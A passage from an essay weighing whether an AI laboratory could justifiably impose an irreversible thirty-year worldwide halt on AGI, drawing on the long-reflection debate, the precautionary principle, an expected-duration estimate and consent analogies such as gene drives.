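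A fixed deadline would help. One reader of Soares's essay, who wanted a treaty instead of a pivotal act, pointed out that Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968 and countries signed it in 1972. If governments could agree that quickly on a successor to the laboratory, the laboratory's leaders would have no good reason to keep control for the other twenty-six years.

Even a process the laboratory did not control could end at the wrong time. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then think carefully before doing anything irreversible. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reports the economist Robin Hanson's objection that people would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could make it last forever. *The Long (Self-)Correction*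 (2026), an essay by Wei Dai, raises the opposite worry that people may stop too early because they overestimate their wisdom. Hanson allows that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible, and the halt is closer to that than to a long reflection. Because the halt has a fixed end, a small group could not extend it by veto, but people who wisely decided to wait longer would need a new agreement.

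### Waiting closes options too

A defender of the laboratory can reply that people could not undo a rival's AGI either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that early decisions about AI, including technical designs and rules for governing it, can become hard to reverse and shape what follows. If the laboratory waits for everyone's permission, a rival may build AGI first and leave people no choice.

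This makes it unreasonable to treat doing nothing as the safe option. Sunstein describes a precautionary principle for irreversible harm, under which people accept some loss to freeze the present situation and stay flexible while they learn more. A halt that nobody can end gives up much of that flexibility, even though the principle seems to support a halt.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AGI will remain too dangerous to build for thirty years and a 90 percent chance that it is already safe, and that five years of research would show which is true. If people could end the halt once they learned that AGI was safe, it would last 7.5 years on average (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30). The laboratory's halt lasts thirty years either way, so it adds an average of 22.5 years without preventing any further catastrophe.

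The calculation assumes that the research is reliable and that people act on it sensibly. If they might end the halt recklessly, that is a reason to make it irreversible. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. But he chose this restraint for himself, whereas the laboratory would impose the halt on everyone else.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies precaution to AGI by requiring developers to show that the risks are manageable, but adds that this does not mean prohibiting AGI. Placing the burden of proof on developers gives regulators a reason to demand evidence from them, but it doesn't authorize one company to stop a rival, let alone for thirty years.

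The defender is right that the rival lacks consent too. Even if the rival's AGI turned out well and everyone came to approve of it, their approval would not have made it permissible to risk their lives. But this does not mean that someone who stops the rival has consent. If a taxi driver is taking a passenger somewhere she never agreed to go, a stranger who seizes the wheel and drives her to a third place does not have her agreement either. The stranger may be justified in seizing the wheel if the driver was heading for a cliff, but that would not justify keeping her in the car once she was safe.

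Biologists face a similar problem with gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, such as mosquitoes. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* explains that individual residents cannot opt in or out of a release that affects a whole area, so the community has to decide together. Existing guidelines provide no clear framework for doing this. A community that decides before a release can still prevent it. AGI and a worldwide halt also affect everyone, so individuals cannot opt in or out of either.
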